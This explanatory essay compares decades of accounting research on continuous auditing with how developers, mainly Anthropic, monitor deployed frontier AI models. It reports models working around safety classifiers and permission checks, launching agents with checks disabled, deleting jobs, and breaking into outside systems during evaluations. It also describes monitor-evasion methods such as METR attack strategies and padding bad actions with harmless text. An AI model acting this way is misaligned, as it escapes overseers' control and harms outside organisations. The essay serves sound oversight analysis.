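# What monitoring of deployed frontier AI models can learn from continuous auditing

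## What is continuous auditing, and how does it resemble monitoring a deployed model?

In continuous auditing, auditors use software to check events and get results as the events happen or soon after. Accounting researchers and a few large companies began to develop it in the late 1980s, as bookkeeping moved from paper to computers that handled transactions all day. The software compares each record, or each day's totals, with a rule or an expected value and sends any mismatch to a person. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, face a similar task once a model is in service. Their software checks very large numbers of recorded sessions and flags a few, and someone has to decide what to do about those. Auditors have been writing about this arrangement for more than thirty-five years, including a fair amount about how it fails.

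### From the periodic audit to the continuous one

An audit is an independent examination of an organisation's records or procedures that ends in a stated conclusion. External auditors work for an outside accounting firm and report mainly for the benefit of investors. Internal auditors work for the company and examine, among other things, its controls. A control is any arrangement that prevents or catches mistakes or fraud, such as a spending limit, a second signature or a password.

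Auditors of both kinds traditionally work in cycles. They draw a sample of transactions from a period that has ended, test it, and infer how reliable the rest are. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, says in its 2025 practice guide *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* that internal auditors often test controls on a fixed cycle, perhaps months after the business activity took place.

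That delay did limited harm while people processed the records by hand, because somebody looked at each one. In *CPAS/CCM experiences* (1996), Miklos Vasarhelyi, an accounting researcher at Rutgers University, used the example of a company that automates its sales invoices. Before automation, a clerk recalculated each invoice and a supervisor signed off on the clerk's work. The computer makes both steps unnecessary, but the company also loses the supervisor's "sniff test" and the chance that a person will notice something very odd.

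Vasarhelyi also thought it naive to assume that a thoroughly tested system stays reliable. Data can take too many paths through a large system for anyone to test them all. A program left unchanged for years can start producing nonsense because someone changed another program upstream. A faulty program, unlike a careless clerk, repeats the same error in every transaction that meets the same conditions. If auditors come once a year, a billing error can reach many customers before they arrive.

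In 1999 the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants jointly published a definition of continuous auditing that later authors still cite. In a continuous audit, independent auditors give written assurance about a subject in a series of reports, each issued at the same time as the underlying events or shortly afterwards. Assurance means a conclusion that somebody other than the auditor can rely on. The definition doesn't require software to do the checking, which matters when counting adopters.

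Eulerich, Georgi and Schmidt, in *Continuous Auditing and Risk-Based Audit Planning*, cite nine earlier works that define continuous auditing, and they conclude that researchers still share no common understanding of it. They define it more narrowly than the 1999 definition does, as a nearly real-time electronic system that automatically audits clearly defined objects against criteria fixed in advance.

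### Two early designs

The field's two founding papers put the auditor's software in different places. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 2018, a reprint of their 1989 paper) put it inside the application that handles the transactions. It used embedded audit modules, which are sections of the application's code that continuously capture information of interest to an auditor. When the application records a payment, for example, the module also runs, and it saves the details in the database if the payment has a feature the auditor specified beforehand. The auditor later reads these records through a separate interface. Groomer and Murthy built their demonstration on INGRES, an early relational database (one that keeps its records in linked tables). They proposed using the results for compliance testing, which checks whether people and programs followed the controls,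 and for substantive testing, which checks whether the amounts are right.

An embedded module monitors every transaction as it happens, but the auditor's code has to run inside another company's live system. Vasarhelyi warned that such probes can slow the system down, and advised companies to install them only when they were already replacing or overhauling the software. Kiesow, Schomaker and Thomas (2016), in *Transferring Continuous Auditing to the Digital Age*, reviewed 94 articles on continuous auditing and still put technical implementation at the top of their list of barriers, because the main designs require extra software in the audited company's systems.

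Vasarhelyi and his colleague Fern Halper avoided the intrusion by working from copies. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018), a reprint of their 1991 paper, describes the Continuous Process Auditing System, which AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for the telephone company's internal auditors. A survey of an internal audit department had identified the large corporate computer systems as a potentially very large exposure, and the auditors needed a way to monitor them.

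AT&T's mainframes already produced regular operating reports for managers. The developers added an instruction that sent a copy of each relevant report across the network to an independent audit workstation. According to Vasarhelyi, this was the only change they made to the application. The workstation stored the raw report and extracted selected fields into a database. Auditors did all their analysis on the workstation, where they could open a flowchart of the billing system and click from the overview into the details of each module.

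The analysis rested on a small vocabulary. A metric is a direct measurement drawn from a report. For billing, the metrics included the number of bills due to go out, the number that the system held back because of a severe error in the data, and the total dollar amount of the bills issued. A standard is the value that a metric ought to respect, and when a metric exceeded its standard, an alarm appeared on the auditor's screen. (Audit papers often write "alarm" for what people who monitor AI models call an alert.) An analytic is a relationship that ought to hold among several metrics. One of Vasarhelyi's examples was:

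dollars billed = invoices received − value of failed edits ± change in retained invoices

Failed edits are records that did not pass the system's own validity checks, and retained invoices are those it carried over to another day. The two sides will rarely match to the cent, so somebody must also decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm, allowing for the season and the day of the week.

Relationships like this can form a chain that follows the records from one end of the process to the other. Vasarhelyi worked through an imaginary system for long-distance calls, in which outside telephone companies send in call records on magnetic tape. Suppose that 2.3 tapes make up one dataset on average, and that each dataset contains 130,000 call messages. One tape should then contribute 130,000 / 2.3, or about 56,500 messages. If the average message costs $0.71, and discount plans take 25% off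 for 47% of the customers, the tape should lead to roughly

56,500 × 0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400

of billing. An auditor who knows how many tapes came in can estimate what the bills should come to, and a gap at any stage shows where to look for missing records. The estimate is only as good as the ratios are steady. If the number of tapes per dataset usually stays between 1.8 and 2.8, it gives a tighter standard than if it wanders between 1.6 and 3.0.

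Experience with the system suggested several levels of alarm. Minor alarms concerned how the auditing system itself was working. Low-level operational alarms went to the managers who ran the billing process. More serious ones went to the auditor and could set off a special audit, and the highest level warned top management of a crisis. The aim was what Vasarhelyi called audit by exception, in which tests that auditors used to perform once a year would run every day and the auditor would step in only when something failed a test.

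The slides in *The coming age of continuous monitoring and auditing* (Vasarhelyi, 2011), which date the AT&T project to 1986–1991, include a screen from its system. The screen plots the percentage of accounts successfully billed on thirteen days between 16 March and 1 April 1989. The figure was at least 95% on ten of those days, and 85%, 67% and 23% on the other three. Auditors at the time typically worked from only a few days of data, so a conventional audit could easily have missed the worst day.

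The prototype ran on two very large financial systems. Its developers had collected their rules from manuals, system charts, managers and auditors, and Vasarhelyi acknowledged that there was "very little validation" of those rules before the system used them. He also thought that most organisations lacked the data and experience to set alarm thresholds properly, and would have to gain both by running such a system. Some of the auditors did not like the idea of a continuous audit, but those who used the system and saw how figures changed over time began to ask for more analytics.

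### Auditing, monitoring and assurance

The same software can count as auditing or as something else, depending on who runs it. A nightly test for duplicate invoices might belong to the manager of the payments office or to the internal auditors. The code could be identical, and the difference is whether the people who receive the results are responsible for the payments.

The IIA uses its Three Lines Model to keep these roles apart. Operating management is the first line, and it owns the risks and runs the controls. The second line consists of functions such as compliance and risk management, which oversee and challenge operating management. Internal audit is the third line and gives independent assurance about the work of the other two. Under this model, continuous monitoring is automated checking that management owns and runs, through either its operating departments or its risk and compliance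 staff. Continuous auditing is similar checking that auditors do. Continuous assurance is the ongoing, independent confidence that the board gets when internal auditors audit continuously and also test whether management's monitoring can be trusted.

The IIA advises auditors to adjust their own work to how much monitoring management does. Where managers monitor little, auditors should test more of the detail themselves. Where managers monitor a whole process thoroughly, auditors can cut back on tests that duplicate it and spend the time checking whether the monitoring is reliable, for instance by looking at how management responded to the anomalies it found and who can change the monitoring software. Auditors may also develop a test and then hand it over to management, but the IIA cautions that they must not end up owning management's monitoring, since this could impair their independence.

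In practice, companies do not always separate continuous auditing from continuous monitoring. Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta (2012), in *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Monitoring Technology Implementation*, surveyed members of an international association of management accountants in 2011. Internal audit owned the continuous auditing system in 77% of the companies that had one, but internal auditors performed the work in only 58% of cases. Elsewhere the work fell mostly to information technology or risk management staff, so a good part of continuous auditing is hard to distinguish from continuous monitoring.

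### The matching parts of model monitoring

A developer deploys an AI model when it puts the model into service, either for customers or for its own employees. Post-deployment monitoring means observing how the model behaves and how people use it from then on. The basic record is the transcript of a session, which contains the inputs, the outputs, any recorded reasoning, and any actions the model took with tools, such as running a program or sending an email. The monitor is the software that reads transcripts and decides what to flag, and is often an AI model itself.

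A monitor sends a message, called an alert, when it finds an exception or an anomaly. An exception is a single record that breaks a stated rule. One example from the IIA is a purchase-card transaction above the cardholder's limit. An anomaly is a statistical departure from expected behaviour, such as an account balance more than 25% away from last year's, and it may have an innocent explanation. For an AI model, an exception might be a transcript in which a user gets help that the developer's usage policy forbids, and an anomaly might be a customer suddenly sending fifty times as many requests as usual.

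| Part of the process | Continuous auditing | Monitoring a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Transaction | Transcript |
| Benchmark | Business rule or expected value | Usage policy or expected behaviour |
| Checking software | Embedded audit module or audit workstation | Monitor |
| Message to a person | Alert (often "alarm") | Alert |
| Person who investigates | Auditor | Reviewer |

Monitoring a deployed model involves the same choice between the two early designs. A check inside the service that examines each request as it arrives resembles an embedded audit module and raises the same concern about slowing the system down. A monitor that reads stored transcripts after the session has ended resembles the AT&T workstation, which did not disturb the billing system but also could not stop it.

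The match is weakest between the business rule and the usage policy. A transaction has fixed fields, so a computer can compare an amount with a limit and get the same answer every time. A transcript is mostly free text, and a rule against assisting fraud has to be interpreted before anyone can apply it. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a given transcript is an exception. Conversations also lack an arithmetic check like the one in the billing chain, where every message that enters must come out as a bill or an error. Most of what auditors know about automated checking comes from numbers in tables, though the IIA now suggests that they use language-processing software to find missing terms in contracts and to scan internal communications for signs of collusion.

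Auditing and monitoring also differ in who does the review. When a developer's own staff examine alerts about its model, they are doing continuous monitoring in the IIA's sense, however carefully they work. The review becomes part of an audit only if someone independent of them does it or tests it.

### How many companies adopted it

The adoption record limits what anyone can learn from continuous auditing, and it seems contradictory at first. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2006) reported that half of the US companies it surveyed used continuous auditing techniques, up from 35% a year earlier. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018), a reprint of an earlier paper, cited this survey in describing continuous auditing as a concept that had increasingly moved from theory into practice. Yet Eulerich, Georgi and Schmidt, drawing on a 2018 EY survey, wrote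 that organisations do not commonly use continuous auditing. Kiesow and colleagues called fully implemented systems "exceptional cases".

Most of the contradiction comes from differences in what each author counted. A PricewaterhouseCoopers partner acknowledged in the 2006 announcement that many of the efforts were manual and not necessarily continuous. According to the business magazine CFO, 3% of respondents described their continuous auditing as fully automated, 41% as entirely manual, and the rest as a mix. Most audited quarterly (57%) or monthly (34%), and 9% audited daily. If those percentages cover only the half of the companies that used the techniques at all, then fewer than one company in twenty audited daily, and one or two in a hundred had automated the whole process.

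The IIA considers that auditors should set the frequency of checks by the risk and the business cycle, so an infrequent check is not necessarily a bad one. Its examples are daily tests for duplicate payments and monthly tests of purchase cards. Still, a developer whose monitor reads transcripts around the clock can learn little from a person who reviews a spreadsheet four times a year. PricewaterhouseCoopers counted such people as users of continuous auditing, while those who found adoption to be rare meant working automated systems.

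Gonzalez and colleagues set the 2006 figures beside surveys by two other accounting firms, KPMG and Grant Thornton, and beside their own.

| State of continuous auditing | PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2006 | KPMG, 2010 | Grant Thornton, 2011 | Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully operational in at least one system | 13% | 7% | 33% (with the row below) | 21% |
| In place, not fully developed | 37% | 13% | (in the row above) | 22% |
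| Planned | 31% | 3% | 67% (with the row below) | 16% |
| No plans | 19% | 77% | (in the row above) | 40% |

These numbers may be unreliable. The accounting firms surveyed companies about a practice they also advise on, and the jump from 19% to 77% without plans looks more like a difference in samples and questions than a change in companies' intentions. Gonzalez and colleagues give the 31% as a share of all companies, but in the firm's own announcement it is a share of those that had not yet started. The 2011 survey by Gonzalez and colleagues rests on 210 usable answers to 9,013 emails, a response rate of about 2%, and people who care about continuous auditing were presumably more likely to reply. Still, in all the surveys only a minority of companies had a fully operational system, and respondents regularly expected to be much further along in two years than later surveys found them to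 be.

Companies seem to have held back partly out of indifference. In the 2011 survey, 76% of those that had not adopted the technology said they had not looked into it yet, while 20% cited a lack of expertise and 17% a lack of money. Companies that did try it had to deal with the technical work, retrain auditors and rewrite their procedures. They also worried about data security, and many got more alerts than they could handle.

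Some systems reached a scale that a model developer would recognise. Vasarhelyi's 2011 slides include the Brazilian bank Unibanco, which used 25 automated procedures to check more than five million customer accounts every day for things like returned cheques and customers over their credit limit. Much of the practical knowledge in the literature comes from the few cases of this kind and the few pilots at companies such as Siemens. Of the 94 articles that Kiesow and colleagues reviewed, 20 described an implementation and only 6 reported experiments. Alles and colleagues remark that researchers led the development of continuous auditing, which they regard as rare for a change of this size. The people who designed the systems therefore also wrote a good share of the accounts of how well they worked.

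Evidence on whether continuous auditing reduces risk came late. *Patience is key* (Eulerich, Fligge and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a company must use it for about three years before audit risk falls significantly. After that, the reduction for each additional year of use ranged from none to 51.6%, depending on the type of risk. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, the data came from a single global food retailer, so the three-year estimate may not hold elsewhere. If monitoring AI models takes similarly long to reduce risk, a developer will probably replace its frontier model several times before seeing a significant benefit.

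## How are frontier models monitored after deployment?

Developers monitor a frontier model in several stages. A fast check runs during the session. A slower check, which developers call offline monitoring because it covers actions the model has already taken, then goes through the stored transcript. Software groups and ranks whatever these checks flag, and a small number of people review the results and decide what to do.

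In its 2026 research summary *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had released information about their offline monitoring. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published sampling rates, flag rates and test results, so its system is a useful worked example.

### What developers look for

The most familiar concern is users violating the developer's usage policy, for example by asking a model to write malicious software or help with a scam. A determined person may spread the work over many sessions, so reviewing the whole account is often better than reviewing a single transcript.

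A model can also misbehave when its user has asked for nothing wrong. This matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent might delete someone else's files, or bypass a permission check to finish a task. Reviewers then need the whole record of what the agent did, including any recorded reasoning, to judge whether it made a mistake or did something more serious.

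Other changes are visible only across many sessions. For example, thousands of people may start using a model for a new purpose, or a safety check may start flagging harmless conversations about one subject. AT&T's auditors looked for this kind of change when they plotted the percentage of accounts billed each day.

### One customer's transcript

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains how Anthropic monitored a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. It gives the example of a customer who asks Claude to open a web page and click a button, then repeats the request a few thousand times. The customer may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

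Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as allowed and forbidden, examine a session while it runs. They have to be fast because the user is waiting. They can block a request or an answer, and some divert the request instead. Anthropic (2026) released a new model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a restricted group. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, when the cybersecurity or biology classifiers flag a query to Fable 5, the system passes it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of interactions, but that figure does not measure how often the classifiers are wrong.

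Classifiers like these would probably not stop the click farm, because each click is harmless by itself. A language model first summarises the stored transcript, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) to a few hundred. The summary records what the user seemed to want and what happened in the outside world as a result.

A second step combines hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one account. The model writes an overview of how the customer has used the service, analyses possible harms, and cites representative interactions. It also assigns the account to one of several tiers of harm, which Anthropic uses to decide what a person should see. Several thousand identical clicks are easy to notice once the summaries are combined.

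A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team then reads the overview. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. If the reviewer confirms the violation, the company can warn the customer or close the account.

Sumers and colleagues asked staff to compare the summaries of single interactions with the originals. The staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. For the account overviews, the researchers measured precision and sensitivity against the reviewers' judgments but gave no figures. The system flagged some things that its instructions didn't list, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from people testing the safeguards, the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

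Staff can also follow abusive users for longer. In a threat intelligence report covering cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) labeled the groups it was tracking and tried to estimate how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of their activity.

| Stage | What happens | Can it stop the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Check during the session | A classifier examines requests, answers or tool calls | Yes |
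| Review of the stored transcript | A language model summarises or scores the session | No |
| Grouping | Software combines sessions by account or pattern | No |
| Human review | A person reads the summary and some originals | No |
| Action | Staff warn or ban the user, or change the safeguards | Later sessions only |

### The developer's own agents

Developers also use their models as agents internally, including for safety research and training new models. Anthropic's April 2026 alignment risk update describes two monitors that check this work afterwards. The output monitor reads only what the model produced, including its recorded reasoning. The full monitor also reads the prompt, which for an agent generally includes the history of the task so far.

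Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 gives the share of internal traffic that each monitor covers. The figures below come from a rud.is blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with recorded reasoning, from common agent software | Output | All |
| Other outputs with recorded reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
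| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Full | 25% |
| Other internal requests with signs of tool use | Full | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Full | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The full monitor also reads anything that the output monitor has flagged.

An agent takes many actions in one session, so a 25% sample is likely to include some of them. If the software picks exchanges independently, the chance that it reads at least one of ten is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all took place in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

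In April, the output monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read, and the full monitor flagged 1%. The full monitor's rate had been 0.3% until Anthropic began to let it write out its reasoning before deciding. Further filters remove 95% of the full monitor's flags, leaving 0.05% of the exchanges. Software then summarises these and picks out the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. Most of the flags are presumably false positives, as is usually the case in a search for rare events.

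When the researchers find something strange, they report it on the company's internal messaging system. Staff then decide how much effort to spend on it, which may mean a task force for a widespread problem or little investigation for a rare one.

The pipeline is one of several ways Anthropic could notice a problem. The contents list of its February 2026 Risk Report also includes checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, informal observation by staff and reports from outside users. In the check on code changes, software reviews changes to the company's infrastructure code after the agent writes them but before they take effect.

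Developers have begun to publish what such monitoring finds. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards at release, Anthropic reported rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. The true rate could be higher, because this figure includes only cases that the monitors detected in the traffic they covered.

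### How often the monitors miss something

Anthropic tests its monitors on transcripts that contain known bad behaviour. Some transcripts come from models trained to misbehave, and others from people or models imitating an attack. A staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks looking for ways to evade the pipeline. The following results are for the full monitor, before and after Anthropic let it reason.

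| Test | Flagged without reasoning | Flagged with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| METR attack strategies of medium effort | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Best attack strategy devised by a person | About 0% | About 0% |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| 20 hard cases from a benchmark for monitors | 90% | 87% |
| The same, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
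| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |

The monitor's sensitivity depends on what the attacker knows. It flagged every synthetic transcript once it was allowed to reason, but the best strategy from the METR exercise evaded it almost every time. Surrounding the bad behaviour with harmless text also lowered the detection rate, although Anthropic considers this test less realistic because the deployed monitor runs many times during one long transcript. The output monitor flagged 96% of a set of stealthy attempts at hidden tasks, but only 72% of a set of synthetic reasoning records. It sometimes missed cases in which the model had considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

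A correct flag achieves little if a later filter discards it. To test the filters, Anthropic mixed five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four of them reached the end of the pipeline. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such transcripts that get through runs from about 28% to 99%. In actual use, a monitor flagged two incidents in which an agent had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the full pipeline brought neither forward. Anthropic thinks they were probably dropped because the filters concentrate on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

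GovAI's main criticism is that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. The test with five transcripts is a partial exception, but it is much too small to overcome the objection. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI points out that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases.

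GovAI wants companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also wants the synthetic attacks to resemble plausible real ones, since the other numbers mean little if the attacks are unrealistic.

Some evidence about detection times comes from incidents during testing. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, because a partner's test environment had mistakenly been left open to the internet. Testing is not strictly deployment, but developers record and scan transcripts from both in much the same way. According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office, one incident from April 2026 went undetected for about three months.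 Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that it should have included. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reported that in August it had found another one from January, a delay of about seven months. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

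Anthropic also ran its current monitors on the old transcripts. Its new monitors for live sessions caught the behaviour reliably, and Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that the company had examined closely. New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Recorded reasoning gives a reviewer information that ledgers lack, but here it made the monitor less accurate.

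Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests were over. It has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Human reviewers had also dismissed some real defects in flagged training environments as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

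### Patterns across all sessions

Anthropic developed Clio to study how people use its models in general while protecting their privacy (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio uses AI assistants to analyse conversations, summarising them and grouping similar ones into clusters, so an analyst sees patterns of use and not what a particular person wrote. Anthropic compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

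Sumers and colleagues describe their method, hierarchical summarisation, as complementary to Clio. Clio gives a broad view across many users, while hierarchical summarisation examines individual accounts in depth. Only the Safeguards team uses hierarchical summarisation.

A broad view can also reveal mistakes in the other stages. According to the article *What LLM Users Want*, Clio found clusters of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifier had wrongly flagged, and others that it had missed. Clio also showed that many users had found prompts that got sexual role-play past the classifier. A team that reads only flagged transcripts would struggle to find the missed cases, because they are never sent for review.

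Clio's developers acknowledge that it cannot establish what a user intended, and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems with different users. It also cannot show what happens after a conversation, such as whether the user acted on the model's advice.

### What the US standards institute found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to survey the whole field in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4). The report draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025 with officials, researchers and companies. It sorts monitoring into six categories and records what practitioners found difficult about each.

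| Category | Question it answers | One reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable answers to check outputs against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for people? | Little knowledge of what users intend |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Models may behave differently when monitored |
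| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects of openly released models are hard to trace |

Much of what Anthropic has published about its pipeline falls under security, which here covers misuse by users and attempts by a model to undermine its own monitoring. The other categories mostly cover things a security team might never notice, such as a gradual loss of quality.

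Several difficulties affected every category. Practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods, and often did not know what to measure or what to do when they found an anomaly. They had little information about how other organisations used the models or what had gone wrong there. New systems arrived faster than human review could expand to cover them, and computing power and qualified staff were expensive. Competition pushed companies to release products quickly, and few had much incentive to report incidents.

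Workshop participants also asked basic questions, including "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The term was similarly unclear in the auditing surveys, which counted quarterly manual checks as continuous auditing. Rao and colleagues do not recommend a frequency and list the right one as an open question.

They also leave open how monitoring relates to auditing. In the IIA's terms, nearly everything Anthropic does with its own transcripts is continuous monitoring. METR's agreement to investigate the evaluation incidents comes closer to an audit, although it concerns particular events and initially runs for eight weeks. One participant asked how anyone could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring. The same doubt has prompted proposals for regular outside audits.

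### What developers cannot see

A transcript may never reach any monitor, even inside the developer's company. Rud.is recounts an incident from the August Risk Report in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company was not logging this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of it because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

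A larger gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, during that time the biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. One software setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so reviewers received nothing that might have alerted them.

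Anthropic had retained raw transcripts, however. According to rud.is, it later ran another model over them, and the model flagged 62 that did not come from people testing the safeguards. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. A separate copy of the records, like the one on AT&T's workstation, lets a company review them later if the check inside the live system fails.

Privacy limits what developers can do with the records they keep. An auditor can estimate how many errors a test has missed by drawing a random sample of the transactions that passed it. Sumers and colleagues consider human review of traffic that no classifier has flagged impractical at the scale of modern AI services, and say it would raise privacy concerns. Developers therefore have trouble measuring sensitivity on real traffic, and rely heavily on synthetic attacks. Aggregation avoids some of the privacy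 problem but loses details that an investigator would sometimes need. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that Clio extracts only general patterns and omits private details.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not keep their transcripts. A classifier can still examine each request as it passes through, but slower monitors have no transcripts to read, and software has none to group by account. This makes it harder to find anyone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. It can also harm the customer. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or access key against that customer's own systems, and it caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time.

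Anthropic has started to restrict the practice. In April 2026, it announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Fable 5 now requires 30 days of retention for safety monitoring, according to Bike4Mind, and some heavily regulated customers will leave because of this, according to a prediction on rud.is. The 30-day period also limits monitoring, since a pattern that develops over several months may be hard to reconstruct from one month of transcripts.

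A developer sees even less when another company builds a product on its model. It may receive the requests without knowing who the end users are or what happens to the answers. The other company knows its users but not the model's internals. Rao and colleagues found that both sides have trouble sharing what they know, because activity logs can contain personal data and contracts may require confidentiality.

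The developer of an open-weight model may not see how people use it. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. The developer receives no transcripts and cannot ban users or withdraw downloaded copies. People can also train the model further for purposes that the developer prohibits, and participants in the NIST workshops said that many organisations do not monitor for this. Whoever runs a copy would have to set up the monitoring, and someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to.

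## What should an automated monitor compare behaviour with?

Every monitor needs a benchmark to compare each record or total with. *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System* (Kogan, Alles and colleagues, 2014) tested a design with two kinds of benchmark. Business rules find exceptions, such as an order to a vendor that the company has not authorised. Statistical forecasts find anomalies, such as ten deliveries on a day that usually has 20 to 30.

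The order to the unauthorised vendor is wrong whatever else happened that day. The ten deliveries may all be in order, and the problem, if there is one, is that other deliveries never arrived. A rule that checks one record at a time cannot detect those missing deliveries, because they have no records.

### Rules first, statistics second

In a manual audit, detailed testing takes a lot of staff time, so auditors compare broad totals first and use the results to decide which records to examine. Kogan and colleagues reversed this order. Software can test every record against every rule with little extra work, so the search doesn't need to be narrowed first. Testing the rules first also removes records known to be wrong before they distort the totals used to build the forecasts. Any remaining anomaly is then more likely to be one that no rule covers.

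*Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing* (Tojiboyev, 2025) gives several reasons why rules miss problems. The data may lack the field that would reveal the problem, the rule may have a badly chosen limit, or the auditor may never have thought of the risk. Statistics help most when nobody has thought of the risk. Tojiboyev proposes that auditors give the anomalies they have confirmed as real misstatements to software, which looks for conditions those cases share and writes them out as a new rule. He chose methods whose rules people can read, so that auditors also learn what the risk is. He tried this on payroll data from a US non-profit.

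An earlier study that Tojiboyev cites derived 30 new rules in a similar way, but only from cases that existing rules had already flagged. He argues that such cases may reveal little about risks the rules don't cover. Auditors therefore have to spend some time on anomalies even when the exceptions look more urgent.

Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2021) added a third layer in *Design and evaluation of an advanced continuous data level auditing system*. Tojiboyev describes this layer as a set of rules for what the organisation's ordinary transactions look like, which treats any departure from them as unusual. Yoon and colleagues tested their design on a construction company's journal entries and found that it made auditing more effective and efficient.

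### What the purchasing study found

Kogan and colleagues used procurement data from ten health-care facilities, covering October 2003 to June 2004. Each activity in the purchasing process, such as ordering or receiving goods, had roughly 330,000 to 550,000 records. The researchers combined the records into totals, fitted several forecasting models to 100 days of data, and tested them on the rest.

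The forecasts were wrong by about 40% on average, whichever model the researchers used. For a facility that expects 25 deliveries, that is an error of about ten on a typical day. If only ten deliveries were made, the count would be 15 below the forecast, which is one and a half times the usual error and hardly conclusive evidence of a problem. Models this inaccurate can detect large problems but are unreliable for small ones. Since every model had about the same error, a more elaborate one would probably not have helped much.

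The researchers planted errors in the test data to measure how well the models detected them. They also compared two ways of handling an error after a model had found it. The first left the wrong figure in the data, so later forecasts were partly based on it. The second, which they called pseudo-real-time error correction, replaced the wrong figure with the right one on the day the error was found. Models that used this correction detected errors better.

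This result generously assumes that an auditor can find the right figure by the evening. The researchers knew it because they had planted the wrong one, but a real auditor has to investigate and may take longer. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the data came from one industry over nine months.

The researchers also compared daily with weekly data. To see why the choice matters, suppose a facility averages 25 deliveries a day, with a standard deviation of five, and the days vary independently. The total for a five-day week then averages 125, with a standard deviation of 5 × √5, or about 11.

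| Problem | Size in daily data | Size in weekly data |
|---|---|---|
| 15 deliveries missing on one day | 3 standard deviations | 1.3 standard deviations |
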